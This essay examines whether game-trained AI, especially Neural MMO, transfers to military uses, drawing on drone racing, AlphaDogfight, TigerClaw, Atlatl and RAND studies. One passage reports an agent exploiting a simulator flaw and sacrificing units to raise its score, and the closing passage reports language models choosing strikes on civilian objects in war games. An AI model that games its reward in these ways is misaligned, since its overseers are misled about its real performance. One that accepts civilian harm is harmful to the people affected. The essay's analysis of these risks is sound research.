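*GameWAM* (2026) reports a test in which a network trained on Minecraft played VoxeLibre, a separate game that is also built of blocks, without further training. It chopped down a tree in 85 per cent of attempts and placed a block in 80 per cent, but killed a cow in only 10 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 20 attempts per task. The researchers chose basic tasks for which a fixed rule could translate the controls between the games, and left out menus because the two games handle them too differently. They present the test as a diagnostic and do not claim broad transfer. *Odysseus* (2026) describes signs of transfer from Super Mario Land to Super Mario Bros., but its model had learned from images and text before it played.

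*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which researchers trained game-playing models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the number of worlds and the model size. Training on more varied worlds improved performance in related worlds but helped little in distant ones. Early in training, the models improved across many worlds, apparently because they were learning to use the interface. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and similar ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that skill with an interface seems to carry over more widely than knowledge of a particular world.

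For Neural MMO, this suggests a lower risk of misuse. Its policies learned to act in a world unlike any real one, through an interface that no drone or exchange uses. Some policies do work outside their simulator. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes one that flies real drones around unfamiliar racetracks, but it was trained for drone racing. A Neural MMO policy that loses most of its advantage on a smaller map is unlikely to work on a battlefield, which supports the makers' claim for the weights they released. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has run the decisive test.

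### Methods and modified games

The argument doesn't extend to methods. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reusing a learning algorithm and reusing trained weights. Their example of a reused algorithm is DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings but trained a separate policy for each. A policy's failure in a new environment therefore isn't evidence that the algorithm that trained it would fail there too. Deng and colleagues' correction method is a technique for getting useful behaviour out of crude simulators, and as such techniques improve, a simulator's crudeness provides less protection.

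Weights are also easy to replace. Choe and colleagues trained a Survival specialist for the full game in just under ten hours on a desktop computer that cost about $4,000. A developer who has a suitable simulator would gain almost nothing by reusing weights from a fantasy game. Because training takes so little time and hardware, it is also easy to train a new policy once somebody has changed the game.

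The argument does not cover a modified game, because both the mathematics and the experiments concern particular pairs of worlds. The simulation lemma compares one game with one real task, so rewriting the rules creates a new pair with a different ε. A developer can also design the interface from the start so that each tile stands for a patch of real ground and each action is a command the drone's autopilot accepts. Most of the mapping is then part of the design.

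The NAO experiments show that transfer to the real world can require very little realism. A point with a position and a velocity is far more abstract than Neural MMO, which has professions, weapons and a market. The point was useful because the researchers chose its few variables to match the robot and corrected its movements with real data. Neural MMO's policies are hard to misuse mainly because nobody has matched the game to a real task in this way, but the game's abstraction doesn't prevent anyone from trying.

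## How realistic must a simulator be for training to carry over?

A simulator can leave out nearly everything about the real task and still be useful, as the robot NAO's walk through the maze showed. But it must match the real task in the respects that matter, and how closely it does so is called its fidelity. The same game can have high fidelity for one task and almost none for another.

Drone racing and air combat provide the best public evidence on which aspects of a simulator's realism matter, because developers in both fields have transferred policies from a simulator to a real aircraft. They had to deal with a sim-to-real gap, the performance a policy loses in that transfer.

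### Fifty seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions on a real track. Each race was three 75-metre laps through seven square gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying too slowly.

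The policy behind this was a small network with two layers of 128 units. At each step it received 31 numbers describing the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners, and the policy's last command. It output the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes. Separate software estimated the drone's position from a camera and a motion sensor, and an ordinary flight controller turned the commands into motor speeds. The policy received no images, so its simulator didn't need to produce realistic ones.

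It did need good physics. The simulator modelled the lift and drag of the propellers, the delay before a motor reaches its new speed, and the effect of power use on battery voltage. It also reproduced the quirks of the flight controller and predicted the motor commands with an error of less than 1 per cent. The policy trained in this simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

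Even so, training in simulation alone was not enough. Real air does not behave exactly as the model predicts, and at racing speed the camera images blur, so the drone's estimate of its own position drifts. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore let a first version of the policy fly three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in all, while an external motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. From the recordings they calculated residuals, the differences between what happened and what the simulator predicted. For the physics, the correction has the form

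real acceleration ≈ simulated acceleration + residual(state, thrust),

where the residual comes from the five most similar moments in the recordings. The position errors were more random, so the researchers modelled them with a statistical method, Gaussian processes, that can generate many different plausible errors. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

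To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran a controlled test in simulation with four settings, combining simple or accurate physics with exact or noisy information about the drone's position. Swift completed the track in all four, losing little time. They also tested a policy trained without any corrections, a policy trained with randomised physics and sensing, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All three finished in the simplest setting, but none completed a lap when either the physics or the position information was realistic.

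Kaufmann and colleagues admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, since only Swift had learned from real flights. They therefore gave the alternatives the same model of position errors and repeated the test with noisy information and simple physics. The alternatives got further around the track, but only Swift finished reliably. This is roughly the result one would expect from the simulation lemma, because small errors add up at every step and a drone at its physical limits has little room for them.

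The corrections are specific to one type of drone, one set of sensors and one track. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, and its vision software depended on the surroundings looking as they had during training. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon says that to win anywhere, the system would still have to handle challenges including wind, changing light and less clearly defined gates. A weapon would face all of these, as well as people trying to deceive it.

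### Varying the simulator instead

Domain randomisation is a way to prepare a policy for reality without measuring reality precisely. The developer varies the simulator during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Swift's drone weighs 870 grams, for example. Somebody who didn't know this could draw a new weight between 800 and 950 grams for each practice flight, along with new values for drag, motor delay and sensor error. If ξ stands for one such set of values, drawn from a distribution p, training looks for the policy π that maximises

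E[V(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

where V(π, ξ) is the policy's value in the simulator with those settings. E means the average over all the draws.

The ranges are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, the real drone may fall outside them. If they are very wide, the policy also has to fly heavy drones with weak motors, and a style cautious enough for all of them may be too slow for the real one. Caution hurts performance more in racing than in most tasks, which may partly explain why the randomised policy did so badly in Kaufmann and colleagues' test. That test covered one version of domain randomisation on a very demanding task, so it doesn't show that the technique fails in general.

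A harder limit is that developers can only vary what the simulator contains. If it has no wind, varying the weights of objects won't add it. Neural MMO's varied maps prepare a policy for new maps, but the variations don't include real-world conditions. Even if a user randomly chose a new damage formula for every game, an agent would never have to allow for its own momentum or find an opponent in a blurred image.

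### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Military research has followed the same path from simulator to aircraft at much greater expense. The AlphaDogfight Trials were a competition run for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funding agency. Eight teams developed agents to fly simulated F-16 fighter jets in dogfights, or close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the point of view of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator. In the final in August 2020, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. The pilot survived the opening passes only in the last fight.

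The simulator was realistic in some ways and crude in others. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), from the second-placed Lockheed Martin team, explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that it used JSBSim, a free flight model that experts generally consider very accurate. The agents set the main flight controls and the throttle 50 times per second, rather than choosing from a menu of manoeuvres, and JSBSim calculated how the aircraft would respond.

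The gun, by contrast, came from the world of games. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, that extended from its opponent's nose. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500, for distances d between 500 and 3,000 feet.

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The agents fired no bullets, and the simulator gave each one its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. DeMay and colleagues concede that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

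These rules are relevant to the claim in Neural MMO's ethics paragraph. AlphaDogfight's weapon was hardly more realistic than Neural MMO's, since it too consisted of health points and a damage formula, yet DARPA considered the exercise a success and went on to real aircraft. Unrealistic weapons were acceptable because the agents were learning manoeuvring, which the simulator modelled accurately.

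The crude parts may still have affected what the agents learned. Heron's agent won mainly through aggressive and extremely accurate attacks from the front. This tactic suits a pilot who always knows exactly where the opponent is, but it might have worked less well with noisy sensors. A 5–0 score in a simulator without that noise is therefore not a forecast of a real fight.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), added some of what was missing. Johns Hopkins APL extended the simulator to fights of two aircraft against one, with missiles and safety considerations. DARPA had originally planned to fly the agents on small drones before full-size jets, but it skipped the drones and used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

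The first flights took place in December 2022, with simulated opponents and weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The agency doesn't specify the differences.

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights, and by the end the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (The War Zone) reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Some of these changes were probably improvements unrelated to the sim-to-real gap, so the number of lines is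 only a rough sign of how much work the move from simulator to aircraft required.

The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but nothing in the simulations stopped the agents from overloading the aircraft's structure. Hefron says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the programme added rules on how "not to break the airplane" before the live fights. If a game doesn't penalise turns that a real aircraft couldn't make, a policy can learn to rely on them and will look better than it is. The safety pilots never had to take control from the agents. Who won the live dogfights is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' advantage in simulation carried over to real flight.

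Sensing was the largest piece still missing. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that the X-62A's agents received the opponent's state directly instead of working it out from radar and other sensors. That state can fit into fewer than 100 numbers, whereas sensors may deliver megabits of data every second, some of it false. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that real enemies don't cooperate. By this account, ACE took tens of millions of dollars, years of specialised work and hundreds of experts, and still left perception to later programmes.

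Sensing matters even more in long-range air combat. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent named Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur steered the aircraft in practice engagements beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Turning tightly presumably matters less at that range than knowing where the opponent is and how far its missiles reach, so a simulator can use simpler aerodynamics but needs better models of radar and missiles.

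### What flight cadets learned from a crude game

Experiments with people seem to contradict this. Space Fortress is a video game that cognitive psychologists designed for research. According to *Looking behind the score*, the player uses a joystick to steer a ship through a flat, frictionless space and fires missiles at a fortress in the middle. A game lasts three minutes. Players gain points for staying inside a hexagon and lose them for leaving it or crashing into the fortress, and they must keep track of several other things at once. The game is a very poor model of an aircraft because it has no air or altitude.

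Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, tested whether the game could nevertheless help cadets at the Israeli Air Force's flight school. Two groups played it for 10 hours each. One group's training concentrated on the particular skills of the game, while the other's aimed at a more general ability to divide attention and cope with a heavy load. A matched third group did not play. Both groups of players scored significantly better in real test flights than the cadets who had not played. The Air Force made the game part of its regular training.

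The size of the effect is less certain. In an interview quoted in Isegoria's *Cognitive Training* (2013), a researcher who worked on the experiment reports a 30 per cent improvement in flight performance, but a blog is a weak source and the quotation doesn't explain what the percentage measures. The design also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain. The comparison group played no other game, so the players may have done better partly because they felt specially selected or tried harder. And since both training methods worked, the comparison with the third group can't establish that attention carried over, because practice with a joystick under pressure could also explain the result.

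The same researcher argues that a simple game may even be better than an elaborate simulator, because it doesn't create an illusion of reality. A simulator that looks real but gets some sensations wrong can teach people to rely on cues that don't exist in an aircraft. The US Army Research Institute found no scientific support for the common belief that a helicopter simulator has to replicate the aircraft to train pilots well.

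Later research gives little reason to expect such benefits from games in general. In *Performance Gains From Directed Training Do Not Transfer To Untrained Tasks*, Lee, Boot and colleagues (2012) tested Space Fortress again. Their participants played for 30 hours, three times as long as the cadets, under one of two training methods. The researchers had expected the training to help with other tasks too. Compared with a group that had played only a little, the trained participants were better at the game but not at the untrained tasks.

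The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they measured different things. Gopher and colleagues chose the game after analysing the demands of flying, and they tested people who were learning to fly. A cadet who gets better at dividing attention can use that skill immediately in a cockpit, but it may be of little use in a task with different demands.

Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, examined the published studies that companies and supporters cite as evidence for brain-training games. They found extensive evidence that people get better at the games, less evidence of improvement on closely related tasks, and little evidence of improvement on distant tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies followed all the practices that the reviewers consider essential, such as suitable comparison groups. These results are discouraging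 because the companies and supporters had presumably picked their best evidence.

Training is more likely to carry over from a game that closely resembles the real task. *An Empirical Evaluation of Transfer-of-Training of Two Flight Simulation Games* compares 37 gamers in three groups: players of Falcon 4.0, a realistic F-16 game, players of Microsoft Flight Simulator, which has civil aircraft, and gamers with no experience of flight games. All performed three typical F-16 tasks in a professional simulator, and the Falcon players did substantially better. However, they had chosen their game themselves, so they may have differed from the other gamers in more than practice. The test also took place in a simulator, not in an aircraft.

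### Shared elements

Psychologists have an old explanation for this pattern, called transfer by identical elements. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike had students practise estimating the areas of rectangles. They improved at this, but not at estimating the areas of other shapes. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, and that a general resemblance is not enough.

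The theory fits both the machines and the cadets. Swift's simulator shared the drone's physics and sensor errors, AlphaDogfight's shared the flight behaviour of an F-16, and Space Fortress, if Gopher and colleagues are right, shared the demands that flying makes on a pilot's attention. But the theory doesn't define what counts as an element, as Simons and colleagues also point out. Thorndike thought that learning Shakespeare's sonnets should help a person to memorise Bible verses. The psychologist William James had tried something similar, learning 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo before and after many days of memorising Milton. His time per line rose from 50 to 57 seconds, though he was tired, and tests on four students gave mixed results. Without a definition, one can explain any result afterwards by saying that the tasks did or didn't share an element.

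The theory is useful for judging risk only if researchers name the elements in advance and then test them. Kaufmann and colleagues did this when they changed the physics and the position information separately and showed that a mismatch in either was enough to make an uncorrected policy fail. Nobody has done this as cleanly for Space Fortress, so the claim about attention is more of a well-founded guess.

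People and policies also start simulator training with different abilities. The cadets could already see, move their hands and follow an instructor, and they were taking flying lessons, so the game needed to add only one thing. A network with random weights has to learn everything from training. Search adds that cockpit layout, the sensation of motion and depth perception may help people connect a simulation with reality but do nothing for a machine. A simulator can therefore train pilots well and policies badly, or the reverse.

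Other software can fill the same role as the cadet's background. Swift's policy needed only 31 numbers as input because one program estimated the drone's position and another controlled its motors. The more of the work such programs do, the fewer elements the simulator has to share with the real task.

### What this means for a game made of tiles

Neural MMO has almost none of the elements needed to train an AI to control an aircraft, drone or vehicle. Its agents step from tile to tile without momentum, and nothing can blur, overheat or break off. Fifty seconds of flight data were enough to correct Swift's simulator because it was already close to reality. Neural MMO can't be corrected in a comparable way because it doesn't model velocity at all. This supports its makers' confidence, though for a slightly different reason from theirs. The game is useless for flying because of how its agents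 move and sense, and it would still be useless even if its spears and spells behaved exactly like modern weapons.

At a higher level of decision-making, Search suggests that an agent could choose targets while other systems fly the aircraft. A simulator for that job can leave out aerodynamics, as command-level war games do, but it needs to be reasonably accurate about how far each side can shoot, how fast it can escape and how reliable its information is. Neural MMO gets these wrong as well, so a policy trained there would learn the wrong priorities. But the reach and strength of its weapons are settings, which a user can change far more easily than the physics of movement.

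A developer who wants realistic flight has better places to start than a tile game like Neural MMO. JSBSim is free, and Search's own environment, Tunnel, fits the F-16's flight dynamics into fewer than 300 lines of simple code. In Tunnel's basic task, the aircraft has to fly through a corridor without touching the walls. The graphics are little more than a red circle with grey lines for wings. Tunnel looks far more abstract than Neural MMO, but it is much closer to a fighter jet in how the aircraft moves, which is the one respect that matters for flying it. With such tools available, Neural MMO adds practically nothing to what a builder of autonomous aircraft can already do.

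Researchers can, however, develop training methods in unrealistic environments. Greco (2026), in a thesis on autonomous air combat, first used toy environments to test observations, rewards and learning algorithms quickly, then moved the same training procedure to JSBSim with realistic aircraft dynamics and safety limits. The toy stage didn't have to produce a policy that could fly. AlphaDogfight also drew on game research. Its simulator used an interface modelled on OpenAI Gym, a common standard for research games, and the software that trained APL's strongest agents began in 2018 as a general framework for learning to play games. That software used self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of itself. The method works the same way whether the opponents are F-16s or characters in a fantasy game.

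## Have abstract games helped to develop military AI?

The AlphaDogfight teams took an interface and a training method from game research, but their simulator modelled an F-16 from the start. Other military researchers have started from a game, and most of them work on command and control, which means deciding where units go and what they do there. Headquarters staff do this with maps and reports, so the flight of a single shell matters less to them than to a pilot.

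Armies also play war games, in which officers fight an imagined conflict according to rules, often with a map and counters. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists four uses for them: testing the forces a country plans to have, exploring variations of a plan, finding tactics for new equipment such as a rifle, and choosing between products to buy. Some of the computer war games it examines divide the ground into hexagons. The makers of Neural MMO compare their game with "real-world counterparts", and a war game played on a grid can be one of these. An agent that plays war games well could influence a purchase or a plan without controlling a weapon.

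### StarCraft II with military symbols

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how the US Army Research Laboratory adapted StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game, to train an "artificial commander" by reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted a simulator that could run faster than real time and in many copies at once, take orders from a learning program, vary its conditions, and model terrain, visibility and weapons realistically. They found none that did all of this, so they adapted StarCraft II, which already had an AI research interface.

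Their scenario, TigerClaw, is an attack by a brigade. The Blue force has to cross a wadi (a desert valley) that is passable at only a few points, defeat the Red force and take certain places. The team loosely based the map on a real area and worked out how many kilometres each tile represents. The map uses the largest grid the game's editor allows, 256 by 256 tiles.

Goecks and colleagues then converted the StarCraft II units into military ones. The Siege Tank became armour, the Marine became infantry, and the Banshee, a fictional aircraft, became army aviation. They replaced the science-fiction pictures with standard military map symbols. They took weapon ranges from public sources and scaled them to the map, and took speeds from the scenario's operations order. They had to estimate damage and health, and chose values that would keep the fight challenging for both sides. Most StarCraft II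 units carry a single weapon, so a unit couldn't represent everything a company of soldiers carries. The researchers concede that the conversion is crude and that better numbers would require experts in war gaming.

They also replaced the game's score, which counts the value of a player's units and buildings. Blue now gained 10 points for crossing the wadi and lost 10 for retreating across it. Each destroyed Red unit brought 10 points and each lost Blue unit cost 10:

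score = 10 × (crossings − retreats + Red units destroyed − Blue units lost).

A Blue force scores 10 × (1 + 5 − 3) = 30 if it crosses once, destroys five Red units and loses three of its own. Under this rule, losing one Blue unit to destroy a Red unit or to get across leaves the score unchanged, though a human commander might value those soldiers differently.

The agent received the battlefield as 20 layers of 64 by 64 values, plus 13 other numbers. It trained in 20 parallel copies of the game, for 8,000 battles, against a built-in opponent that follows hand-written rules. The total may have been higher, because the paper also puts the training needed at over 40 million steps, or about 64,000 battles at its stated speed. In 100 test battles, the agent scored slightly more on average than a human player did in 10, and lost fewer Blue units.

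This is a modest result because the comparison uses one person's ten battles, Goecks and colleagues don't report how good that person was, and the agent had practised against the same opponent it faced in the test. They write in their introduction that trained agents can "significantly outperform" human and doctrine-based baselines, but that claim is too strong for the comparison with the human player in StarCraft II.

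### The same battle in a military simulator

The laboratory also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator that a defence contractor developed for planning and rehearsing missions. OpSim connects to the software that US Army headquarters use to share a picture of the battlefield. OpSim wasn't designed for AI, so the team added an interface in the OpenAI Gym format, as AlphaDogfight's developers had done.

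For the agent, the military simulator was in some ways more abstract than the game. The agent received 17 features, such as a unit's position, damage, ammunition and distance from the goal, but no map images. It had 12 actions, including moving in four directions, halting, firing and calling for fire support. It earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when Blue's units were destroyed or damaged. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre remaining to the goal. For a unit 20 kilometres away, five steps of delay therefore carried the same penalty as losing a friendly unit.

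The agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, using 39 parallel workers. By the team's figures, a TigerClaw mission lasts eight hours in real time, so that many missions would take almost 200 years. The team compared the agent with a rule-based commander, a program that military experts had written from army doctrine. Over 100 test battles, Blue lost an average of 0.4 units and Red lost 8.4 under the trained agent, compared with about 4 and 5.4 under the rule-based commander. The agent sent only its tanks and armoured infantry into the fight and held its vulnerable units back.

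Those large differences show only that the agent did better than one set of rules in one simulator. No human officer played the OpSim version. The agent's tactic is sensible, though a human planner would probably have thought of it too.

The team trained a new agent for OpSim with a closely related algorithm rather than reusing the trained StarCraft II agent, whose inputs and outputs would have had to be rebuilt. The two versions share only the scenario and the training approach, which fits the evidence from other games that training methods transfer more easily than trained policies.

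In early experiments, an agent also found and exploited a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues don't say which of the two simulators had the flaw. In TigerClaw it could have ruined the exercise, since the mission is difficult because there are few crossing points. A plan that depended on such a shortcut would fail as soon as a real tank reached the wadi. The researchers warn that such behaviour often goes unnoticed until somebody examines the trained policy closely. They add that an agent that looks for loopholes can help developers find and repair a simulator's faults.

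They also worried that the agents sacrificed units when this raised the final score. The penalty for losses was meant to prevent that, but they found it hard to balance against the other goals. Neither reward function penalizes harming civilians. A more realistic tank wouldn't have corrected either problem, because both come from what the designers chose to reward.

### Atlatl

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for American officers, use an even simpler game called Atlatl, which has turn-based combat on a grid of hexagons. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, call its combat model "purposefully simplistic". *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black's (2024) doctoral dissertation, explains that a basic environment allows fast experiments that wouldn't be possible with operational or highly realistic simulators.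 Neural MMO's developers gave much the same reason for using tiles.

In several respects, Atlatl is the simpler of the two games:

| | Neural MMO | Atlatl |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Square tiles | Hexagons |
| One piece stands for | A single character | A military unit |
| Starting strength | 100 health points | 100 strength points |
| Reach of an attack | Three tiles | One hexagon (infantry) |
| Supplies | Food, water, ammunition | None in the agent's observation |
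| Usual goal | Survive or complete tasks | Damage the enemy and hold cities |

In Atlatl, a unit leaves the game when its strength falls below 50, and the enemy collects its remaining points, so destroying a unit is worth 100 points in all. The cities are worth a total of 24 points per phase of the game. If there are two, a side earns 12 points per phase for each one it controls, so holding one city for a little over eight phases is worth as much as destroying a unit. These rules don't describe any particular weapon.

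Black, a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, used the game to work on a problem of scale. Agents that received the whole board did well on boards of about 5 by 5 hexagons but poorly on larger ones, because the amount of information grows with the board. Black compressed any board into a grid of 7 by 7 cells centred on the unit whose turn it is. The unit's immediate surroundings stay exact. Everything farther off goes into the 24 cells along the edge, one for each 15-degree slice of the horizon, and counts for less with distance. The weight w of something at distance d is

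w = 1 up to 3 hexagons, and w = 1 − 0.9 × (d − 3)/4 between 3 and 7.

An enemy 5 hexagons away counts for 0.55, and one 7 hexagons away counts for 0.1. Beyond 7 hexagons the weight falls very slowly, so the agent still gets a faint signal of distant forces. Over 100,000 games per model, agents with this compressed view consistently did better than agents with the full view as the scenarios became more complex.

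Other ideas in the same project had mixed results. Black and Darken report a 62.6 per cent improvement from a system that predicts, at every step, which of several trained or hand-written behaviours will score best, and uses it. Black also tested a hierarchy of agents, in which a "commander" sets goals for "managers", which then set goals for single units. This did not improve performance in his first tests.

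The game is no more realistic than a civilian one, but parts of its design make this military research. The map symbols let an officer read the board at once, though they do nothing for a learning agent. The pieces stand for units rather than individuals, and the score rewards taking and holding ground, which is a common military task.

The larger difference is in how the researchers plan to use the results. Black and Darken want a superhuman agent that could advise military planners and decision-makers, and the last of their five research areas is to move their framework into a more realistic combat simulation. Atlatl is the first step toward that, and its simplicity helps at this stage. Somebody could take the same step in a civilian grid game. The compressed view, for instance, isn't specific to infantry and would work equally well for an agent looking for water.

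Military researchers have deliberately chosen a combat game with less detail than Neural MMO because it helps them develop methods. This weakens the ethics paragraph's inference that abstract games are useless for military AI. But it doesn't follow that Neural MMO would have helped these researchers much. A simple hexagon game is easy to write and can be built with the right pieces and goals, while a user of Neural MMO would first have to remove the fishing and the spells.

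### RAND's ten games and ten command tasks

The best argument on the other side comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US Air Force. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared ten games and AI test environments with ten command processes. The games ranged from tic-tac-toe to Go, poker and StarCraft II. The processes included planning air attacks, finding missing personnel and choosing new targets for nuclear weapons.

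The team rated each game and command process from 0 (absent) to 4 on ten characteristics that can make a problem hard. The characteristics include changing conditions, scarce data, misleading signals, unclear goals, incomplete information and serious consequences. The median game had 2.5 of the ten, and the median command process had 9. StarCraft II had five, while choosing new nuclear targets had all ten.

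The rules of a game stay the same, while a commander's instructions and the enemy's forces change from day to day. A game is its own simulator, so it can generate as much practice data as needed, but only dozens of past cases exist for the recovery of missing personnel. Military sensors also pick up noise, some of which the enemy creates on purpose. Walsh and colleagues conclude that these differences cast doubt on whether systems developed on games will work in military settings, and that algorithms optimised for games are not easy to adapt to most command tasks.

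In one of their own case studies, they compared two programs for recognising targets from the air. One used reinforcement learning alone, and the other combined it with recommendations from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. Only the combination held up when the sensor data was noisy.

Goecks and colleagues cite the RAND findings. The two studies are compatible because they answer different questions. RAND compared unmodified games with the full difficulty of real tasks, while the Army team changed a game and solved a narrow scenario in it. RAND's ratings are judgements, based partly on interviews with serving officers, and they don't test whether anything learned in a game carries over to real tasks. For example, a game with no serious consequences gets a 0 for risk, but that rating has no bearing on whether a method developed in the game is any good.

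The report supports the case for abstract games on one point. It finds that games and command processes are about equally complex, since planners can leave out low-level detail too. For example, a cruise missile flies through continuous space, but the person who plans its route only sets a series of waypoints. The report also recommends that the Air Force build new test environments that are closer to command tasks, which is roughly the aim of TigerClaw and Atlatl.

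None of these studies provides evidence of battlefield performance. TigerClaw's agents fought programmed opponents in simulators, Atlatl's agents played a board game, and RAND's comparison is a set of ratings. In 2024 Black and Darken wrote that no AI agent had yet been shown to outperform humans generally at war gaming. Abstract games have helped military researchers, but it is unclear how much of this research has reached a working system.

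### Methods and software

The reuse of methods is easier to document. TigerClaw's agent learned with an algorithm called A3C and used a network adapted from one for Atari games, with a memory component added. RLlib, a general training library, managed the parallel games. Suarez and colleagues used the same library to train the baseline agents for the 2021 version of Neural MMO. Atlatl follows Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, and uses the public library Stable-Baselines3.

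Goodman and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse. They write that chess, Go, StarCraft II and similar games are not directly relevant to real war games, but they pick out techniques that succeeded in those games and could still be useful. Their best example is proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used in Neural MMO's 2023 baseline. Researchers first used it to control simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics program that they rank last among the study's environments for similarity to war games. OpenAI later used it to beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team combat game that they rank near the top. An environment's resemblance to war was therefore a poor guide to whether its methods would be useful in war.

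PufferLib, the software built for Neural MMO, could in principle follow the same route. *PufferLib* (2024) credits it with making the 2023 Neural MMO competition possible. Getting an environment of this kind to run at all can otherwise take weeks, but with PufferLib, participants could train competent agents in as little as eight hours on one desktop computer. Neural MMO was difficult to work with because it has many agents, a population that changes as agents die, and observations and actions with many parts. A simulated battle has all of these features.

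PufferLib also connects to Stable-Baselines3, the library that Atlatl uses, so a military researcher could easily adopt it. But it contains no learning algorithms of its own, and nothing in the paper suggests military use. The Army's agents were trained before it existed. PufferLib might contribute to military AI, but its contribution would be smaller than that of the public algorithms and libraries that these projects are known to have used.

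### What the funding shows

The US Air Force sponsored part of the 2021 work on Neural MMO, alongside a private fellowship and a scholarship. For the 2023 version, the Navy gave Suárez and colleagues a grant from a programme for university research, and AI companies and a non-profit group supplied computing power.

The sponsorship makes it hard to argue that the project had no connection with military interests. The ethics paragraph would be more informative if it mentioned the grant, which appears only in the acknowledgements.

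But the funding doesn't show that an agency used the game, asked for particular features or obtained a military capability from it. According to the 2021 acknowledgement, the paper's conclusions don't represent Air Force policy. The sponsors also didn't need to fund the work to get the software, which is free to everyone under an open licence. The Air Force Research Laboratory also commissioned the RAND report that found games very unlike command, so its funding can't be read as an endorsement of using games to train AI for war.

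The evidence is stronger for TigerClaw, whose researchers worked for the Army, named a military task, changed the game to fit it and built the same scenario in a simulator linked to command software. Comparable evidence for Neural MMO would be a military version of the game or a defence project that builds on its code. TigerClaw and Atlatl don't use Neural MMO's code or agents.

### Language models in war games

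Since 2023 military interest has shifted towards language models, which can read a written scenario and propose a plan without first playing thousands of battles. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists American defence contracts for such systems. The most relevant is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. According to the unit's description, it combines language models with simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming". It is meant to draft operational plans and orders and to play out possible courses of action automatically, under human supervision. It is intended first for the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

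In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office also gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Drinkall says the contracts are for AI agents for work such as planning, intelligence and, in the July contracts, targeting. These descriptions cover what the systems are supposed to do and include no results.

Thunderforge and OpSim are closer to real-world use than Neural MMO was. If Thunderforge works as described, a simulated battle helps to decide which plan a commander sees. A mistake in the simulation can then matter even if no trained policy operates a weapon, because an officer who trusts the result can pass it on as an order. OpSim's link to command software raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

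War games can also expose dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on a model. Drinkall had three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions and recorded which targets they attacked. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. A measure of the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

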